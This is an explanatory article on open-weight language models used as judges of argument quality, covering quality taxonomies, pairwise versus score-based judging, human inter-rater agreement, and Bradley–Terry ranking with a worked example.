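# Open-weight language models as judges of argument quality, compared with human rankings

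## What does it mean for a language model to judge argument quality?

Judging an argument's quality means saying how good it is, or which of several arguments is best. Argument search engines and writing tutors need thousands of these judgments. Human raters are slow and cost money, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge". A model judge is a model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve downloadable models as judges against the preferences of crowdworkers.

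Which argument is better depends on what the judge looks for. Suppose two people want a city to ban plastic water bottles. One writes: "Our tap water passes the same safety tests as bottled water, and the city pays to collect the empties. A ban would save that money and leave nobody without safe water." The other writes: "Every bottle you throw away will outlive your grandchildren. Is one cold drink worth leaving them our rubbish?" A judge who cares about logic will probably choose the tap-water argument, because its two reasons, if true, strongly support a ban. The grandchildren argument gives only one reason, which supports recycling about as well as it supports a ban. But it is vivid and written directly to the reader, so a judge who cares about moving an audience might well choose it. Neither writer says what people should drink when the mains supply fails, which is the first objection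 an opponent would raise.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and drew from them a taxonomy that later studies, including the one by Ocampo and colleagues, build on. The taxonomy has three main dimensions, with eleven sub-dimensions under them. Logical quality, or cogency, is whether the premises (the reasons offered) support the conclusion. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well the argument persuades its audience. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how well the argument helps to settle the disagreement.

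| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Local acceptability | The premises are worth believing |
| Logical | Local relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion |
| Logical | Local sufficiency | Together, the premises are enough to draw the conclusion |
| Rhetorical | Credibility | The author comes across as trustworthy |
| Rhetorical | Emotional appeal | The feelings it stirs make the audience more open to it |
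| Rhetorical | Clarity | The language is correct, unambiguous and to the point |
| Rhetorical | Appropriateness | The tone suits the issue |
| Rhetorical | Arrangement | The parts come in the right order |
| Dialectical | Global acceptability | The audience accepts that this is a fair thing to argue, and a fair way to argue it |
| Dialectical | Global relevance | It brings the dispute nearer to a conclusion |
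| Dialectical | Global sufficiency | It answers the objections one could expect |

*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) describes the fifteenth dimension, overall quality, as the rater's subjective weighting of the other fourteen. "Local" refers to the link between premises and conclusion within one argument, and "global" to the argument's place in the wider debate. Under the taxonomy, raters judge whether premises are acceptable, meaning rational to believe, because it is often unclear whether they are true.

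An argument can do well on some of these and badly on others. Wachsmuth and Werner discuss a short argument that working for the common good can change the world, with Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as proof. They find it well organised, with premises that are mostly acceptable and relevant. It is less clear whether three names and the text's "many more" are enough to establish the conclusion.

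Real arguments rarely divide as neatly as the invented pair above. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 texts from debate websites on all fifteen dimensions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Two example texts in their paper, one for and one against a ban on plastic water bottles, both got a majority score of 3 for overall quality. The text in favour of a ban scored 2 for cogency, and the three experts gave its effectiveness a 3, a 1 and a 2. The text against a ban scored 3 on everything except emotional appeal. It answered the pollution objection in advance by pointing to compostable bottles, and it was the only one of the 320 texts with a majority score of 3 for answering objections.

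The main dimensions are also correlated. In the expert scores, the correlation between cogency and effectiveness was 0.81. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.63 for the same pair in crowdworkers' judgments of 1,271 arguments (*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*). The theory predicts some of this correlation, since good reasons are one means of persuasion, so a model may give similar logical and rhetorical judgments without confusing the two. Gienapp and colleagues took the overlap as a sign of one underlying quality and calculated an overall score from the three dimensions, whereas Wachsmuth and colleagues asked their experts to rate overall quality directly.

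Applying the taxonomy means turning each dimension into a question, and some of the disagreement between models and crowdworkers could come from the wording of that question alone. Gienapp and colleagues wanted questions that people without training could answer, so they asked which text had "the better logical structure", which had "the better style of speech" and which "would be more useful in a debate". Ocampo and colleagues took their human labels from that dataset, but in their basic prompt they asked the model which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically "stronger", without giving a definition. The crowdworkers and the models therefore did not answer quite the same question. "Style of speech" is much narrower than persuasiveness, and Wachsmuth and colleagues had left "strength" out of their taxonomy because its meaning is unclear. A strong argument may mean one that persuades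 people or one that should persuade them.

### Scores, choices and orderings

A judge can score a single text on a scale (pointwise judgment), choose between two texts (pairwise) or put a whole list in order (listwise). In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) used pointwise judgment, asking models to rate qualities such as an argument's clarity as 1, 2 or 3. Ocampo and colleagues used pairwise judgment, showing the model Argument A and Argument B and requiring it to answer "A", "B" or "Tie".

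Absolute scores are hard to give consistently, and Gienapp and colleagues trace this to two causes. Raters who lack background in the subject have no fixed idea of what "medium quality" looks like, so two of them can read an argument the same way and still label it differently. People also don't perceive the steps on the scale as equal, although researchers often average the scores as if they were. Comparing two arguments is simpler because raters can judge each one against the other, though they still disagree.

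When model judges score answers, they tend to reuse a few values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores. When GPT-5 compared two answers side by side, it nearly always picked one, although it could declare a tie, and this was substantially more accurate than choosing by score.

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, agreed much more closely with human graders when it compared student essays in pairs than when it scored them directly. On school essays, agreement was 0.194 with direct scoring, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.670 when a further step turned the model's comparisons into scores. On essays by learners of English, the figures were 0.021 and 0.633. Not all of the gain comes from comparing pairs, because the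 further step used a small neural network, trained on the model's comparisons and given text representations from an OpenAI model. Direct scoring also improved, to 0.391 and 0.356, when the prompt broke the marking scheme into separate traits, but it remained well below the pairwise results. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise reports that pairwise judgments tend to be more stable and closer to human ones.

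However, a comparison can produce a winner even when two arguments hardly differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two small OpenAI models whose average scores for paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. The same models still named winners when made to choose, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), though, the close pairs that account for much of this inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering a ranking. In a related finding about human judgments, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) reported that individual scores and pairwise choices agreed when two arguments were far apart in quality, and suggested saving the more expensive comparisons for close pairs. That advice suits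 model judges less well, because their answers are least consistent on close pairs.

Scores and pairwise comparisons can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that score one text lower than another but prefer it in a direct comparison. It also documents judges that prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Comparisons can require many more judgments, since 64 arguments need only 64 scores but have 2,016 possible pairs. Showing the judge the whole list at once avoids this, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that the task becomes much harder and that position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears, gets worse. The same paper warns that pairwise judges, including humans, are influenced more by surface traits such as length and tone. Some uses need an absolute score despite its faults. *RealMath-Eval*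 (2026) points out that grading against a rubric is one of them, because a student who hands in one piece of work wants a mark for it.

### Open weights and model sizes

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights so others can download them and run the model on their own machines. Users of a closed model send their text to the provider and get an answer back. The OECD's *AI openness* describes a spectrum of openness, on which a developer may release the weights but keep the training data private. Of the five model families that Ocampo and colleagues tested, only Olmo fully discloses its training data, so it is hard to check whether the others were trained on the test arguments.

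The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Ocampo and colleagues sorted their twelve models into three size groups, which also differ in how many H100s (costly data-centre processors) they need.

| Group | Models | Parameters | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mistral-7B, Llama-8B, Olmo2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Command-R-7B | About 7–8 billion | One |
| Medium | Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-22B, Olmo2-32B, Mixtral-8x22B | About 22–141 billion | Up to two |
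| Large | Llama-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Command-R-104B | About 70–104 billion | Up to four |

The medium and large groups overlap because the two Mixtral models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for each piece of text. Mixtral-8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, more than any other model in the table, but only about 39 billion are active at a time. The newest of the twelve models is from March 2025, and later open-weight models perform better than all of them.

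Ocampo and colleagues chose open-weight models for reproducibility and transparency. A downloaded model does not change, so another team can run the same file years later. With a closed model, this is not guaranteed. Shibata and Miyamura wanted to rerun an earlier essay-scoring method that relied on GPT-3.5, but the model was no longer available and they had to use GPT-4o instead. Recording a dated version name, as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues did with "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613", helps only while the provider keeps that version running. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the fact that nobody can recall released weights as a safety problem. It may well be one, but it also makes experiments easier to repeat.

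Privacy is another reason. The OECD mentions health care and national security as fields where data are too sensitive to share with a third party, and a school could have a similar worry about student essays.

Cost also limits which models researchers can test. Ocampo and colleagues had twelve models each judge 13,952 pairs on three dimensions, with three kinds of prompt, three times over. These roughly 4.5 million judgments would be expensive with a provider that charges by the word. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues left GPT-4 out of a far smaller study because of its price. Running a model locally also costs money. The same team had planned to include the open-weight Llama 2, but the 7-billion version did not follow the instructions, the 13-billion version gave seemingly random scores, and they lacked the hardware for the 70-billion version.

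### Three ways of asking

A prompt is the text that gives a model its instructions. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving examples. Ocampo and colleagues used a very short zero-shot prompt in which they presented two arguments, asked which was stronger on one dimension, and allowed three answers. They did not name the topic, so the model had to infer it from the arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the model the issue, the author's stance and a definition of the quality being judged.

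Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the prompt. Ocampo and colleagues used three for each topic, one with the answer "A", one with "B" and one with "Tie". They deliberately picked clear cases, using the pairs with the widest gaps in human-derived scores for "A" and "B" and the tied pair with the narrowest gap for "Tie".

Chain-of-thought prompting normally means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Shibata and Miyamura did this by having the model explain itself before naming the better essay. Ocampo and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their chain-of-thought prompt turns the sub-dimensions into a list of questions (which argument is more acceptable, which has the clearer style) and tells the model to think step by step, but it permits only the final label as output, so the model never writes intermediate steps that it could build on. This is in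 effect a zero-shot prompt with a checklist, and a weak result from it is little evidence of how well the same models would judge if they could write out their reasoning first.

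## How far do human judges agree with one another?

When a model and a person disagree about an argument, the model may have misjudged it, or people may disagree about it too. Researchers therefore compare model-human agreement with agreement among humans, which they often treat as a ceiling. If two people agree only moderately about the same arguments, a model can't agree closely with both. For argument quality, this ceiling is low where researchers have measured it, but nobody has measured it directly for the labels that Ocampo and colleagues used.

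The two most important sets of human judgments here are Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality and Webis-ArgQuality-20. For the first, Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 texts. The second contains crowdworkers' comparisons, which Gienapp and colleagues collected and Ocampo and colleagues reused.

### Three experts

Wachsmuth and colleagues gave their experts a good chance of agreeing by first running a pilot, in which seven of the paper's authors scored 20 comments on every dimension. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and then three of them scored the 320 texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that these three were chosen for their agreement in the pilot, which would have inflated the measured agreement, but Wachsmuth and colleagues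 give availability as the reason.

The table shows alpha as Wachsmuth and colleagues reported it in 2017 and as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recalculated it in 2024. It also shows how often all three experts gave the same score, and how much students who rated the same texts agreed with one another.

| Dimension | Alpha, experts (2017) | Alpha, experts (2024) | All three experts gave the same score | Alpha, students |
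|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 40.1% | 0.38 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 27.0% | 0.43 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 32.6% | 0.36 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 37.2% | 0.35 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 42.1% | 0.41 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.23 | 37.8% | 0.36 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 42.8% | 0.35 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 29.3% | 0.27 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 17.4% | 0.39 |
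| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 26.6% | 0.39 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 41.4% | 0.35 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.39 | 31.6% | 0.37 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.26 | 21.7% | 0.38 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 44.7% | 0.27 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 44.1% | 0.41 |

The 2024 figures for the experts are lower than the 2017 figures on all fifteen dimensions. Neither paper explains why, but it is probably because the 2017 figures cover only the two experts who agreed most, while the 2024 figures cover all three. The data seem to be the same, because both papers report the same number of texts on which the experts were unanimous for every dimension. For cogency, that number is 122 of the 304 texts that remained after both teams left out 16 that not every expert considered an argument. The two teams may also have used different versions of alpha, which can weigh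 large and small disagreements differently.

The lower figures are a fairer upper limit to expect of a model, since choosing the pair of judges who agree most overstates human agreement. Later papers, including those by Gienapp and colleagues and by Wachsmuth and Werner, have tended to repeat the higher range, 0.26 to 0.51, without mentioning that it describes only a pair.

Including the third expert lowers alpha most for appropriateness, from 0.36 to 0.17. Wachsmuth and Werner measured how far each expert's scores were from the majority score. For appropriateness, the average distance was 0.46 points for one expert, and 0.30 and 0.26 for the other two.

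Raw percentages make agreement look higher than alpha does. At least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension, and Wachsmuth and colleagues cite this in support of using the corpus to evaluate automatic methods. But with three raters and three possible scores, at least two would match 78% of the time if they all scored at random. Unanimity can also be misleading. The experts were unanimous most often on global sufficiency (answering objections), yet alpha for that dimension is only 0.17. Few of the texts answer any objections, and 231 of the 304 got a majority score of 1. Raters who nearly always give a 1 will often agree, even if they can't recognise the exceptions.

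### Students rating the same texts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recruited 108 undergraduates to see how people without training would rate the Dagstuhl texts. They gave each student ten arguments and simplified the definitions. Local acceptability, for instance, became "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." Some students did not finish and others rated the wrong arguments, which left 248 arguments with at least three ratings.

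The students agreed with one another more than the experts did on ten of the fifteen dimensions. On average, alpha was 0.36 for the students and 0.30 for the experts. This is weak evidence that students are more consistent, because 163 of the arguments had more than three ratings, and for these the team kept the three that agreed best. If four students had rated an argument 3, 3, 3 and 1, dropping the 1 would leave perfect agreement. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues mention this selection as a possible cause of the students' higher figures, along with the clearer definitions.

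They also calculated alpha over all the dimensions together, and the order reverses, with 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students. The experts' combined figure is higher than twelve of their fifteen separate ones, probably because combining the dimensions also counts agreement that some qualities are rarer than others. Three experts who all give high marks for relevance and low marks for answering objections will appear to agree, even if they differ about which texts are exceptions. The 0.40 is therefore too high a ceiling for a model that judges one dimension at a time.

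Alpha between students and experts was only 0.25. Some of the gap may come from the selection of ratings, which raised agreement among the students but did not necessarily bring them closer to the experts. The students also gave high scores more often than the experts and worked from different definitions. A model that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would disagree with the students about as much as the experts did, so any claim that a model agrees with humans needs to identify the group of raters.

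More education does not seem to solve the problem. Gienapp and colleagues describe an earlier project in which students from a national foundation for the gifted scored 437 arguments on the three main dimensions. The students were interested in social questions and were educated to at least bachelor's level, but reliable scores were still hard to get.

### One crowdworker per pair

Webis-ArgQuality-20 is about four times the size of the Dagstuhl set. Gienapp and colleagues searched a collection of 387,606 arguments from debate websites for texts on 20 topics and found 1,610. Five crowdworkers voted on whether each text was an argument, and 339 were rejected. Workers then compared the remaining 1,271 in pairs, judging logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. They saw one good and one bad example with explanations, and earned $0.08 for every five comparisons.

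The team collected 41,859 judgments, 13,953 for each of the three dimensions. The 13,952 pairs that Ocampo and colleagues gave their models are therefore almost exactly the full set.

Only one worker judged each pair on each dimension, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed, and the dataset provides no human ceiling for individual comparisons. The documentation by Webis (2020), the research group that publishes the data, lists the two arguments and the answer ("A", "B" or "Tie") but no identifier for the workers, so nobody can use these fields to find out whether a few careless people produced many of the odd labels.

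In an earlier abstract, Ocampo and colleagues called these labels "expert pairwise comparisons". In the current abstract they call them human comparisons, and in the paper they correctly attribute them to crowdworkers. Readers of the earlier version could easily have taken the results as evidence of agreement with experts.

Gienapp and colleagues used one worker per pair so that they could cover more pairs for the same money. They tested this on 20 topics from a dataset by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych, with 32 arguments per topic. Five crowdworkers had compared every possible pair of arguments within a topic and said which was more convincing. Gienapp and colleagues ranked each topic's arguments using all 2,480 judgments. They then discarded most of the judgments, ranked the arguments again, and checked how closely the two rankings correlated.

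To decide which pairs to keep, they divided the arguments into *k* equal groups and arranged the groups in a ring. They kept a pair only if its two arguments were in the same group or in neighbouring groups. A higher *k* means smaller groups and fewer comparisons. These are their results with one judgment per pair:

| *k* | Judgments per topic | Comparisons per argument | Correlation with the full ranking |
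|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (every pair) | 496 | 31 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 368 | 23 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 176 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 80 | 5 | 0.66 |

For Webis-ArgQuality-20, a correlation between 0.82 and 0.92 seems a reasonable guess. The dataset was annotated with *k* = 8, the setting that gave 0.82. But its topics have about 64 arguments on average, so the groups are twice as large and each argument takes part in about 22 comparisons, close to the 23 comparisons at *k* = 4, where the correlation was 0.92.

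This guess may be optimistic, though. The judgments that Gienapp and colleagues kept were also part of the full set, so any mistakes in them affected both rankings and made the two look more alike. The full ranking is also an imperfect record of what people think, and the workers who judged Webis-ArgQuality-20 answered different questions about different arguments. If the guess is right, a model that ordered the arguments exactly as a much larger crowd would order them would still correlate with the published ranking at only about 0.8 to 0.9.

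The ceiling on agreement is probably lower for single pairs than for rankings, because a ranking averages out some of the mistakes in an argument's 22 or so comparisons, whereas the label on a pair depends on one person's answer. Gienapp and colleagues note that in Habernal and Gurevych's data, the best-ranked worker on each pair matched the combined label 93.5% of the time, but a typical worker would presumably do worse.

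Researchers could estimate agreement indirectly from the published labels. Every argument was compared with every other in its group, so they can count how often the crowd preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A quarter of all triples of arguments would form such a cycle if workers chose winners at random, and none would if they all shared one clear ordering.

### When lawyers compare arguments

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates which legal argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.116, barely better than chance.

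These comparisons were hard because the cases came from appeal courts whose own judges had disagreed, four language models had written the arguments, and both arguments in a pair supported the same side. The result shows how low agreement can fall when all the arguments are fairly competent, as they also are when someone uses a model judge to choose between drafts by other models. It is weak evidence of how often lawyers would agree when comparing a good argument with a bad one.

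The graduates agreed somewhat more about the models that wrote the arguments than about individual pairs of arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, in 66% and 59% of its comparisons, although only the first figure was statistically significant. They differed on Gemini 3 Pro, whose arguments won 33% of the time with one graduate and 48% with the other. Totals like these can be informative even when the individual choices are noisy, just as a ranking is more reliable than the comparisons behind it.

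### Is disagreement a mistake?

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), Julia Romberg and colleagues argue that several judgments of one argument can be valid at once. On this view, disagreement is information about the raters and the argument, and researchers should keep it. Taking a majority vote is sensible if there is one right answer about an argument's quality, because disagreement then means that somebody is wrong. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, name the subjectivity of these judgments as one of the two main hurdles to progress in the field, along with the variety of ideas about what quality is.

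The perspectivist case is easiest to make for rhetorical quality, because audiences differ in what persuades them. The three Dagstuhl experts gave effectiveness scores of 3, 1 and 2 to a text in favour of banning plastic water bottles. The corpus's rule for three-way splits made the majority score 2, the same as if all three had given it a 2. A model that predicts 2 therefore counts as correct, although two of the three experts gave a different score.

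Logical quality is a harder case for perspectivists. People can reasonably differ about whether a premise is believable, but a rater who thinks an irrelevant reason is relevant to the conclusion has made a mistake. Raters might therefore agree more closely on logic than on rhetoric. The experts did, with alphas of 0.27 to 0.41 for the three logical sub-dimensions and 0.17 to 0.26 for the five rhetorical ones. The students' scores fit this pattern less well, since they agreed slightly more on effectiveness (0.41) than on cogency (0.38).

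Judges sometimes disagree because they read the task differently. Suttle and Lillis also had two research assistants count the separate arguments in each of fifty legal submissions, and their counts matched for only one submission. The researchers found that one assistant had used a broader definition of a single argument and so consistently counted fewer. Neither assistant was careless, and averaging their counts would have produced a number that fitted neither definition.

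A distinctive perspective is often difficult to tell from inconsistency. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple statistical model to predict each Dagstuhl expert's scores from features of the text such as length, spelling and pronouns. The model predicted one expert's scores fairly well but was almost no use for another's. They suggest that the more predictable experts may be more reliable, or may be more influenced by surface features. If the second explanation is right, the unpredictable expert could be the one paying most attention to the reasoning. Asking the same people to rate the texts again some weeks later would help distinguish perspective from inconsistency, because a person's perspective should affect both sets of scores, while a slip usually won't be repeated.

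Judges can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer texts. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, the correlation between a text's length and its quality score is between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the dimension. Gienapp and colleagues considered whether workers were voting for longer texts without reading them. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so they attribute much of the effect to very short texts that deserved low scores. That seems plausible, since it takes some words to give a reason, but a bias towards length could still explain part of the correlation. Wachsmuth and Werner found a similar pattern in the experts' scores. If people share this bias, a model that also has it will match their judgments more closely than a model without it.

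### Could a model replace one of the raters?

Since humans disagree, a fair test of a model judge is whether it agrees with people as well as another person would. Suppose three people have rated the same arguments. A researcher measures how well the first person agrees with the other two, then how well the model agrees with the same two. If the model does at least as well, it could have taken the first person's place without lowering agreement. The researcher repeats this for the second and third person, because one of the three may be an outlier whom almost any model could beat. Calderon and colleagues (2025) call their test for replacing human raters the "alternative annotator test".

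Wachsmuth and Werner made a similar comparison in 2020 with their simple statistical model. They measured how far the model's scores and each expert's scores were from the experts' majority score. The humans had an advantage because each expert's own vote counted towards that majority. Even so, the model came closer to the majority score than one of the experts did on five of the fifteen dimensions.

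This result is less impressive than it sounds because 235 of the 304 texts have a majority score of 2 on emotional appeal. A program that answered "2" every time would be off by about 0.23 points on average. Two of the three experts were off by more than that (0.25 and 0.27), and the statistical model was off by only slightly less (0.22). Replacement tests therefore need a measure that corrects for chance, which would give no credit to a program that always gives the same answer.

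The test is also easy to pass when the humans hardly agree, so passing means much more when they agree well. The two law graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, and random guessing would match either of them on about 90. A model could do as well as a law graduate on those data and still be almost useless for picking the better argument.

A related approach compares the model with the average of several people. According to PromptLayer's *estimating contribution quality in online deliberations using a large language model*, a summary of research at Stanford University, a model's scores for contributions to online discussions were often closer to the human average than individual people's scores were, though groups of three people could do better than the model. Averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks, so agreement between individuals is not a strict ceiling on how well a model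 can agree with the group's average.

Some researchers check only whether a model's scores correlate with human ones. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used model judges to score computer-generated arguments, including arguments for banning single-use plastics, and report that the scores correlate with human annotations. This supports their method, but correlation does not by itself show that the model could replace a human rater. A judge that scored every argument one point higher than humans did would correlate perfectly with the human scores without ever matching them.

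Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added a model's ratings to human ratings to see whether overall agreement rose. This is a weaker test than replacing human ratings with the model's, because several runs of the same model tend to agree with one another, and that alone can raise overall agreement.

A replacement test needs several people to have judged the same items. The Dagstuhl set meets that condition, and its publishers provide each expert's scores. Webis-ArgQuality-20 does not meet it, so Ocampo and colleagues could not have run such a test on its labels.

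## How do comparisons become a ranking, and how is agreement measured?

Comparing arguments two at a time produces a list of winners and ties. To turn this list into a ranking, Gienapp et al. and Ocampo et al. use the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each argument's opponents. Counting wins alone would rank an argument too low if it happened to face strong opponents. Researchers also need to measure how closely a model's labels or ranking match the human ones.

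### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each argument a positive number, its strength. If two arguments have strengths *a* and *b*, the probability that the first beats the second is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

An argument of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same probability, because only the ratio matters. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) fixes the scale by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so an argument's strength is its odds of beating an average argument.

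An argument's score is the natural logarithm of its strength. The probability that one argument beats another depends only on *d*, its score minus the other's, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). A lead of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1, whether both arguments are good or both are poor.

The ranking model assumes that each argument can be described by one score, which is the same for every judge, and that the result of one comparison does not affect another. If judges prefer W to X and X to Y but prefer Y to W, the model has to treat part of that pattern as chance.

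### Four arguments and eight comparisons

Suppose people compare four arguments, W, X, Y and Z, with these results:

| Pair | Result of two comparisons |
|---|---|
| W and X | W won both |
| X and Y | X won both |
| Y and Z | Y won both |
| W and Z | One win each |

Each argument took part in four comparisons. W won three, X and Y won two each, and Z won one.

Let *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* be the four unknown strengths. The likelihood is the probability of getting exactly these results, which is the product of the eight separate probabilities:

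[*w*/(*w*+*x*)]² × [*x*/(*x*+*y*)]² × [*y*/(*y*+*z*)]² × [*w*/(*w*+*z*)] × [*z*/(*w*+*z*)]

The best estimates are the strengths that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms in that sum that contain *w* are

3 log *w* − 2 log(*w*+*x*) − 2 log(*w*+*z*)

At the maximum, the slope with respect to *w* is zero, so 3/*w* = 2/(*w*+*x*) + 2/(*w*+*z*). Multiplying both sides by *w* gives

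3 = 2 × *w*/(*w*+*x*) + 2 × *w*/(*w*+*z*)

The left side is the number of comparisons that W won, and the right side is the number it should win on average, given the strengths. The same equation holds for each of the other arguments, so fitting the model means finding strengths that predict every argument's total wins. For a fixed list of pairs, the strengths depend only on these totals. For example, the totals and the strengths would be the same if W had beaten Z twice and the other pairs (W and X, X and Y, and Y and Z) had each split their comparisons.

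The equations usually have no neat solution, but a computer can approach one by repetition. Rearranging the last equation gives *w* = 3 / [2/(*w*+*x*) + 2/(*w*+*z*)]. Start with every strength at 1, and the right side gives W a new strength of 3/2, or 1.5. The matching formulas give 1 for X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z. Putting these four numbers back into the formulas gives 1.67, 1.11, 0.86 and 0.43. X has now moved ahead of Y, because the second pass takes into account that X faced W, the strongest argument, while Y faced Z, the weakest. Further passes, with the geometric mean reset to 1, settle on these values:

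| Argument | Wins out of 4 | Strength | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 2.44 | 0.89 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 0.41 | −0.89 | 4 |

These strengths give W a 64% chance against X and an 86% chance against Z. Over two comparisons with each, W's expected wins are 1.29 + 1.71 = 3, as required. W gets only 64% against X, despite beating it twice, because Z beat W once. The three clean victories in a row from W down to Z suggest that W is far stronger than Z, but the split between W and Z suggests a smaller gap. The best fit is a compromise that narrows every gap in the chain.

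This repeated calculation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and it can be slow. On simulated data with 1,000 competitors and 50,000 comparisons, Newman found that it took about 1,270 passes on average, while a slightly rearranged formula took 12. Both give the same strengths. But Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the faster formula can fail to converge if all the strengths are updated at once rather than one at a time.

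### When the comparisons don't determine a ranking

Z's single win over W narrows the gaps and also keeps the estimate of W's strength finite. If W had won both comparisons with Z, it would have beaten everything it met. Raising its strength would then always raise the likelihood, so the best estimate would be infinite.

In a comparison graph, an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Han and colleagues explain that, in general, the best estimates are finite and unique only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any argument to any other. In the example, the arrows run from W to X to Y to Z and, because of the upset, back to W. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the condition another way: it must be impossible to split the items into two groups so that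 one group won every comparison between them.

That includes splits with no comparisons between the groups, as in Webis-ArgQuality-20. Its crowdworkers compared arguments only within each of the 20 topics, so the labels can't show whether the best argument on one topic is better than the best on another.

Regularisation avoids both problems by adding a little invented data. Gienapp and colleagues add a dummy argument that has one win and one loss against every real argument. These results connect every argument to every other through the dummy, so finite estimates always exist. Newman justifies the invented results as equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that an argument's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

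Dummy results also move the scores towards the middle. In the example, giving each argument one dummy win and one dummy loss would change the scores from 0.89, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.89 to 0.57, 0.14, −0.14 and −0.57. If W had beaten Z twice, the regularised scores would be 1.43, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.43, large but no longer infinite. Researchers can give the dummy results more or less weight, and Gienapp and colleagues cite a suggested range from 0.1 to 10. At 10, each argument would have the equivalent of 20 dummy comparisons beside its 22 or so real ones, so the choice of weight can matter considerably.

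Regularisation also puts the 20 topics on one scale, but only by assuming that the average quality of arguments is the same for every topic. Adding up the equations for all the arguments on a topic shows that their average chance of beating the dummy must be one half, so a topic full of excellent arguments would get the same average as a topic full of poor ones.

### What to do with ties

The basic model doesn't allow ties, but crowdworkers chose "Tie" for 14% to 18% of the pairs in Webis-ArgQuality-20, depending on the dimension. Gienapp and colleagues handle ties with an extension that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. It assumes that judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold, τ. With θ = e^τ, an argument of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + θ*b*), and loses with probability *b*/(*b* + θ*a*). The remaining probability is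 the chance of a tie. If θ is 1, that chance is zero and the extension is the same as the basic model. If θ is 1.5, two equally strong arguments tie 20% of the time, and two arguments whose strengths differ by a factor of four tie 13% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates θ along with the strengths.

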